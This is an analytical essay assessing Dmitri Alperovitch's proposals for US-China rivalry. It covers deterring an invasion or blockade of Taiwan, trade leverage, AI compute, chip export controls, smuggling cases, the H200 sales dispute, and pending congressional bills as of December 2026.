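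Taiwan was already waiting for almost $30 billion of American weapons. It received the first two of its long-delayed F-16V fighters in October 2026 and three more in November. Montgomery told the FDD audience that Harpoon anti-ship missiles would take nine years from order to delivery. He blamed bureaucratic incompetence rather than a special reluctance to arm Taiwan. At that pace, a missile ordered in 2026 would arrive in 2035, after the years Alperovitch forecasts as most dangerous.

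### What if the ships are coast guard cutters?

Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks Washington is preparing for the wrong crisis. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) imagines Chinese coast guard vessels starting "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships bound for Taiwan's main ports. Anti-ship missiles would be a poor response, because Taiwan would have to fire the first shot.

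Alperovitch told the FDD panel that China could take Taiwan only through a full invasion. Leningrad and Sarajevo did not surrender under siege, he said, and Taiwan grows plenty of rice and vegetables and is warm enough that nobody would freeze. If China imposed a blockade, he would have Taiwan declare independence and Washington give Beijing 24 hours to lift it. If Beijing refused, the United States would recognise Taiwan's independence, leaving China further from its goal than before the blockade.

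He is probably right that a blockade alone would not make Taiwan surrender. But Beijing might settle for less, such as forcing shipping companies to accept its right to inspect their cargoes. Taiwan is also more exposed than he suggests, since by his own figure it imports about 98 percent of its energy. It shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity. The ultimatum could be a serious mistake. Beijing has long said it would go to war over a formal declaration of independence, so the threat might turn a customs dispute into the invasion he wants to prevent.

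### Trade as a threat

In the economic half of his plan, Alperovitch wants to make the United States less dependent on China and China more dependent on the United States, which he calls "unidirectional entanglement." He rejects general decoupling, a broad break in trade, because allies would not join in and because it would leave the United States with no exports to withhold from China.

He would leave most consumer goods alone. His usual example is toys, which few people would want to fight a Cold War over. He told ChinaTalk that toys are the largest American import from China by value, but smartphones and laptops are far ahead. He was closer in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he said that China makes 85 percent of the imported toys Americans buy.

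Many countries mine critical minerals, but China does as much as 90 percent of the processing and refining, depending on the mineral. That figure is about right for rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and missiles. Alperovitch calls the problem solvable and wants refineries built in the United States or close to mines in friendly countries. In 2025 Beijing restricted rare earth exports, and Washington eased some of its own trade measures in the truce that followed. FPRI (2026) still described China's hold on these minerals as a "chokehold" after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

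Alperovitch would warn Beijing that if it invaded Taiwan, it would lose access to American technology and, as he told Quartz, could no longer buy chips anywhere in the world. He would add that Taiwan's chip factories would be useless to China, because the United States and its partners could sabotage the equipment or stop maintaining it. The threat works only while China still needs foreign chips, which conflicts with his wish to restrict sales now. It also depends on allies, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply much of the industry.

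Alperovitch would use tariffs freely against China and sparingly against friends. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 2 April 2025, the day Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, he said he wished the administration would rebalance trade more gently. But he supported Trump's demand that Europe spend more on defence, since most American forces in Europe would leave for the Pacific in a war with China. He told the FDD panel that China could threaten to hit Tokyo or Manila if the United States fired missiles from Japan or the Philippines. He expected Japan to permit the launches anyway, but was much less certain about the Philippines. Washington has a strong reason not to start trade disputes with these governments if it needs them to put their capitals at risk.

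### Could the United States defend Taiwan at a bearable price?

James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to Alperovitch that the United States may be unable to defend Taiwan without sacrifices Americans would reject. In that case, describing the island as vital invites Beijing to call Washington's bluff.

Alperovitch replied that Taiwan's importance is not a new idea, since General Douglas MacArthur called it an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" in 1950. He asked what would be important if Taiwan were not, and argued that losing it would mean losing Asia, which produces almost 40 percent of the world's output. This explains why he thinks Taiwan is worth defending, but it doesn't answer Lindsay's question about whether the United States could defend it and what it would have to sacrifice.

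The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has better evidence on that question than Alperovitch offered. In January 2023 it published the results of 24 war games of a Chinese invasion in 2026. In most of them Taiwan survived with American and Japanese help. But the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, hundreds of aircraft and about 3,200 lives in three weeks. It also ran out of its best long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week, which supports Alperovitch's argument about munitions. The results suggest that a defence was feasible, but with very heavy losses. Whether Americans would accept those losses is a political question that war games can't settle.

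His plan largely aims to avoid a war by deterring an invasion. He told the FDD panel that even a failed invasion would be a disaster. But deterrence depends partly on whether Xi believes an American president might intervene, and events in 2026 have made that harder to judge.

### Trump, Xi and Taiwan in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. US policy has not formally changed. According to FPRI, Trump did not move in May from "not supporting" Taiwan's independence to "opposing" it, a change that Beijing wants. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency, he also used the old wording in Shenzhen, saying that the United States does not support independence.

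Trump's remarks around the May summit were less reassuring for Taiwan. He described a $14 billion arms package as a "good negotiating chip" and said he had discussed arms sales with Xi. Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales, but Trump seemed to dismiss this as old. When reporters asked whether he would defend the island, he said only he knew. He also complained about the idea of travelling 9,500 miles to fight a war. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, insisted nothing had changed.

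The arms package was still waiting for Trump's approval in November, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, argues in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that the pause emboldens China and weakens deterrence. A Hoover Institution commentary disagrees, arguing that Taiwan has always given Washington leverage over Beijing and that critics mistake a delay for surrender. An earlier package of $11 billion is going ahead, which favours Hoover's view. But withholding weapons gives Washington leverage only if Beijing will make concessions to prolong the delay, and Taiwan would then go without the weapons. Cooper takes a more balanced view in *A False Sense of U.S.-China Security*, arguing that the May summit may have made war less likely in the short term but reduced stability later.

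By Alperovitch's standards, military deterrence is weak this year because munitions are short and a large arms order is on hold. In 2024 he told ChinaTalk that Trump might abandon Taiwan or might threaten nuclear war over it, and that this uncertainty could make Beijing hesitate. This kind of strategic ambiguity deters Xi only as long as he thinks the US might really intervene.

Relations have improved without any equivalent of the Berlin Wall. However, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about a "fragile US-China detente", and in Shenzhen Xi was still warning of "great turbulence" over Taiwan. The improvement does not refute Alperovitch's Berlin argument, because the détente he has in mind is more than a fragile truce.

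### Coexistence, not regime change

Alperovitch's goal is to keep China inside the first island chain, and poorer and less powerful than the United States, for as long as necessary. He does not expect or seek a collapse like the Soviet Union's, which ended the first Cold War. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised containment in the 1940s, expected the Soviet system to fail if the West outlasted it. Alperovitch thinks this strategy worked partly because the Soviet Union held many nations together by force. He does not think China will break up, and he expects that a nationalist government in Beijing would want Taiwan as much as the Communist Party does.

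He therefore disagrees with Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican chairman of the House select committee on China. In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, they argued that the United States should win the competition rather than manage it. Alperovitch takes them to mean the end of Communist rule, and says he is "done with" regime change. Kanapathy told him on the FDD panel that he had misread them, and that they wanted Reagan's kind of containment, in which a system fails through its own contradictions. Kanapathy was probably right that they did not propose to overthrow anyone. But they did hope that Chinese people would explore other forms of government, and Alperovitch's strategy does not depend on this happening.

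*The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today’s U.S.-China Rivalry*, from the United States Institute of Peace, warns that Cold War thinking can feed Chinese fears of an American master plan to bring down the party. Keeping China permanently weaker would do little to calm those fears, even if Alperovitch sincerely accepts coexistence. The nearest equivalent to Kennedy's tacit assurance to Khrushchev about East Berlin is Washington's position that it does not support Taiwan's independence, which Alperovitch would threaten to abandon in a blockade.

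### Is time on Washington's side?

Alperovitch believes the United States can win by waiting. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China's economy is 25 percent smaller than America's and its growth has slowed to single digits, so "mathematically speaking" it will never catch up unless something dramatic happens.

The first figure was out of date and understated his case, since at market exchange rates China's economy was about 25 percent smaller than that of the United States in 2021 but about 36 percent smaller in 2024. But the mathematics is wrong, because a smaller economy catches up if it grows faster. China reported growth of 5 percent in 2024, against 2.8 percent in the United States. At those rates, with constant prices and exchange rates, China would catch up in about 21 years, or about 14 if it started only 25 percent behind. It has lost ground in dollar terms since 2021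 because its prices have stagnated and its currency has weakened, and either trend could reverse. China's economy is already larger when measured by what money buys in each country, and that measure matters for how many ships and soldiers it can afford.

He also says that China is running out of workers, capital, resources and willing trading partners. The population has fallen every year since 2022, though by less than 1 percent in total, and local governments have heavy debts. His point about trading partners is weaker, because China's trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion in 2025 even though several countries had raised barriers to Chinese cars.

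Even if China is weakening, it may not become more patient. The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in their 2022 book *Danger Zone* that rising powers become most aggressive when they sense that their best years are ending, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor. Kanapathy said that a stagnant economy would not slow China's military build-up and might speed it up. Alperovitch agreed that stagnation had not slowed Putin's build-up.

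Alperovitch expects invasion to become nearly impossible between the mid-2030s and early 2040s, as Taiwan and Japan strengthen their defences and new submarines arrive under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. If Xi agrees, he has a reason to attack before then. Alperovitch wants Chinese leaders to think each morning that "Today is not the day to invade Taiwan", while still imagining that tomorrow could be. That requires them to believe they lose nothing by waiting. Many of them may believe this, since FPRI describes a growing conviction in China that the country is rising while America declines. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that such overconfidence is good for the United States. The danger would come if Chinese leaders lost that confidence before the missiles and mines were in place.

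## Which technologies does he call decisive, and what would he do about them?

Alperovitch ranks compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, above every other technology, and foundational chips second. Foundational chips are the older, cheaper types found in almost all electronics, and he fears China could withhold them in retaliation. His fullest account of both is the *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), which he submitted to the House select committee on China for its hearing on 16 April.

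### Is compute the real constraint?

Alperovitch told the committee that countries are held back in AI by a lack of computing power rather than of talent, data or money. The United States and China both have good researchers and plenty of money, he argued, and large models trained on general data routinely beat smaller ones trained on specialised data. He quoted the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap model shook American stock markets in January 2025: "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

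He added that DeepSeek needs twice the computing power of its foreign rivals because it cannot get the best technology. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave that figure in a 2024 interview and attributed it to weaker model design and training methods. Those weaknesses reflect a shortage of know-how, so talent seems to matter more than Alperovitch suggests.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings who testified at the same hearing, gives reason to doubt the point about money. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) attributes China's shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, so Alibaba could not buy chips on that scale even without export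 controls.

Chan agrees that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute alone decided the competition. He thinks Beijing is also competing to make models cheaper, spread them through the economy and build them into robots and cars. An American lead in the best models would not guarantee a lead in any of these areas.

### A lead that never closes

Alperovitch expects AI systems to eventually speed up their own improvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He says the first country to reach that point will have "a compounding advantage that may never be closed."

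Compounding alone would not make a lead permanent. If China reached the same point eight months later and then improved just as fast, it would stay eight months behind, though the gap in ability would grow. China would never catch up only if it lacked the compute to follow the same path or if the United States used its lead to hold China back. This second claim therefore depends heavily on the first.

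Reports from Google DeepMind in late 2026 give mixed evidence on whether self-improvement has begun. In October the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Self-improvement may arrive gradually, with no clear threshold for one country to cross first.

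### How he would keep chips and models from China

Alperovitch wants no licences granted for exports of advanced AI chips to China, "period". Chinese law can compel any company to help the military and intelligence services, so he thinks a promise of civilian use is worth little. He would also ban sales of any electronics to firms such as Tencent, which he says the Pentagon has designated as a military end user. The list he cites is actually a list of "Chinese military companies", and being on it does not by itself restrict exports to a firm.

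Finished chips are only part of the problem, because China could make its own if it had the machines. It imported $10.7 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2016 and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent. In dollars, imports from the United States still rose, from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. Imports from everywhere else rose from about $8 billion to $46 billion, so American controls cannot do much alone. (The fall in share overstates the decline of American toolmakers, which also ship from factories in Singapore and Malaysia.)

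Alperovitch wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling too. If they refuse, he would use the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. He would extend the controls to DUV lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. China cannot buy the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories pass each wafer through DUV machines several times to print finer patterns. Chan says this wastes many chips and raises the price of the rest, but it works well enough for Chinese firms to plan a fivefold increase in advanced production within one to two years.

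Smuggling is the next gap, and the cases Alperovitch lists have quickly grown larger. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over 400 Nvidia chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand. In December they announced Operation Gatekeeper, involving at least $160 million of chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with working to divert servers to China, in a scheme that allegedly produced $2.5 billion in sales. Moolenaar (2026) says in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* that this would, if proved, be the largest export control violation in American history. At around $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy some 67,000 chips. That is a lot for one smuggling ring, but Chan notes that American data centres are deploying hundreds of thousands.

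Alperovitch proposes two remedies:

- More civil penalties. They need less proof than a criminal conviction, and the government could fine a company, revoke its right to export or bar it from public contracts.
- Location checks on chips after sale. The best-known method times how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Alperovitch says his own design needs no GPS receiver, and that the checks would help investigators but could not switch a chip off.

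Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Alperovitch cites a plan by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Malaysia. He wants cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must.

His last measure targets distillation, in which a developer sends millions of queries to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. He wants the FBI to work with American laboratories to find, prosecute and shut down the networks of fake accounts that send the queries. Chan also wants to stop distillation but thinks it explains only part of China's progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations of their own.

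### Foundational chips

Alperovitch calls his second danger a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz", after the narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil. He says that China aims to supply 80 percent of its own chip market and 56 percent of the world's by 2030, and that it already has more manufacturing capacity than Taiwan or South Korea. He expects state support to do for foundational chips what it did for steel, solar panels and electric vehicles. If foreign producers stopped making these chips, Beijing could cut off supplies whenever Washington tightened its controls on AI chips.

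This part of the testimony is better supported than most. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. The chips were simple and cheap, but Honda had to cut production in North America without them. Beijing had used its hold on rare earths in a similar way earlier that year.

An ordinary tariff on Chinese chips would miss most of them, because they reach the United States inside finished products. Alperovitch therefore wants a tariff on the Chinese chips inside imported goods and an early-warning system for overcapacity. Customs officers would need to know which chips are in a washing machine or a car, which many manufacturers don't know themselves. The Trump administration announced a tariff on Chinese chips in December 2025 but set it at zero until June 2027.

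### The fight over the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. That morning a US attorney in Texas had announced Operation Gatekeeper, which had intercepted some H200s. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Alperovitch called Trump's decision "a disaster". He said Washington was getting nothing in return and Beijing had not even asked for it. He also said that chips inside China would go first to the military and intelligence services, which cannot put secret data on a public cloud in Malaysia, and that American agencies were already short of chips.

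He compared the decision with selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and said that nobody had considered it then. In fact, the American manufacturer Control Data applied to sell Moscow a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of the time. The Carter administration refused in 1977 after a public argument. Earlier in the decade, the US government had let a smaller Control Data machine go to the nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

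Alperovitch predicted that compute would "now flow into China", but most of the chips did not arrive. In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Substantial deliveries began in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the H200s and did not explain why.

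Alperovitch had predicted on the same podcast that Beijing would restrict H200 imports to protect demand for chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. But he did not expect the limits to block most of the supply.

### The argument for selling

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who build on its chips and its programming software, CUDA, will stay reliant on American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

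Alperovitch replies that "chips aren't cocaine". He thinks any company can leave CUDA within months, because Google and Amazon have designed their own chips and leading American models were reportedly trained on them. That is good evidence that the richest companies can switch, but weaker evidence that others can. Chan notes that Huawei's newest chips work more like Nvidia's, which makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch. Huawei would have had little reason to copy CUDA if CUDA had never kept anyone from switching.

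A better argument for selling is that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a larger market. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument and recommends selling China capable chips but not the best. Chan's figures fit it. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, whereas Chinese companies had 41 percent in 2025. Chan says China's push for self-sufficiency goes back decades, but that American controls greatly accelerated it.

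Alperovitch answers that Xi would support Huawei whatever Washington did. The chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that he is right about the present, because Beijing turned away American chips that its own companies wanted. They don't show that he was right about 2022, because the controls may have helped make Beijing so determined to support Huawei that selling it chips can no longer change its mind.

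A second Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026), defended the H200 decision by arguing that AI progress had hit a plateau, so a short delay to China would gain the United States little. That premise has not held up well, as Google DeepMind's own index of its models' abilities kept rising steadily through October.

Chan's position is more convincing, and it is closer to Alperovitch's than the hearing might suggest. Chan supports controls on the most advanced chips and equipment, and said that controls "have bought us some time", according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. But he wants most of the effort to go into fixing American weaknesses, above all in electricity supply. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. If American data centres run short of power, keeping chips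 from China will not help them.

### How far behind is China?

Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations in April 2025 that DeepSeek was a year to 18 months behind the best American models. In December he said the leading Chinese models were at most 12 months behind. In April 2026, Chan estimated the gap at "several months or more".

Alperovitch's first estimate was probably too high, so the gap is probably closing more slowly than these figures suggest. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close on many tests to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The American lead therefore seems to have fluctuated rather than shrunk steadily. Such comparisons may understate that lead,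 because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

It is harder to explain why the controls have not widened the gap. Restricted technology may still be reaching China, in which case better enforcement would help, or the controls may be too weak to stop China from keeping up, even if fully enforced.

DeepSeek is Alperovitch's main example of a leak, though his accounts of it differ. In April 2025 he said it had trained its model on Nvidia's H800. In December he said it had used the H100, which "until recently" was not restricted. The first account is correct. DeepSeek's technical report lists a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and Washington had restricted the H100 since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, to fall just below the legal limit. Chinese companies could buy it until Washington banned it in 2023. Alperovitch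 also said most people believe DeepSeek had smuggled H100s as well, but its report mentions none. On the published evidence, the leak came from a badly drawn rule rather than a failure to catch smugglers.

China would make some progress even if export controls were perfectly enforced. Chan describes models that save compute by using only a small part of their network for each word, and others that do so by storing their numbers less precisely. According to the February Brookings commentary, the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

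The best test of Alperovitch's view of compute is what happens when Washington closes a leak. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that leaks have mattered a great deal and supports his view.

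### What Congress may give him

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and his prepared statement said it had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips, CBS News reported.

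The same day, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A year earlier, Nvidia had helped get a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed. It would have given American buyers priority. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, so the terms could still change.

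| What Alperovitch wants | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No licences for advanced AI chips | The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Allied controls on chipmaking equipment | The MATCH Act would restrict sales by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their rules |
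| Location checks | The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | The November rule already requires licences, and the AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access |
| Action against distillation | The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a separate bill in April |
| Tariffs on foundational chips inside products | Not in the three bills |

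Alperovitch backed all three bills in April, but they would not give him everything he wants. Washington could still license the H200 case by case. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

### Denial or leverage?

In April 2025 Alperovitch wanted China to stay dependent on American AI and chips, so that the threat of a cut-off would hang over it "like a sword of Damocles". A year later he wanted China to get no advanced AI chips, which would greatly weaken that threat.

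He could reply that China would still buy other things from the United States and its allies, such as ordinary processors and chip-design software. Equipment controls also fit both aims, because a country that cannot make chips has to import them. To keep China as dependent as possible, Washington would withhold chipmaking equipment but sell the chips. Alperovitch opposes selling them because they would strengthen the Chinese military at once, while the leverage would matter only in a crisis that may never come. His choice is reasonable, but it gives up much of that leverage.

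His criticism of Nvidia further weakens the threat to stop selling chips to China. He told ChinaTalk that once Huawei's chips catch up, Chinese companies will switch to them "in days or weeks". If so, chip sales would not create lasting dependence, and the threat would frighten Beijing less each year. Beijing already seems wary of dependence, since it has left its own companies short of compute while H200s sit in Hong Kong.
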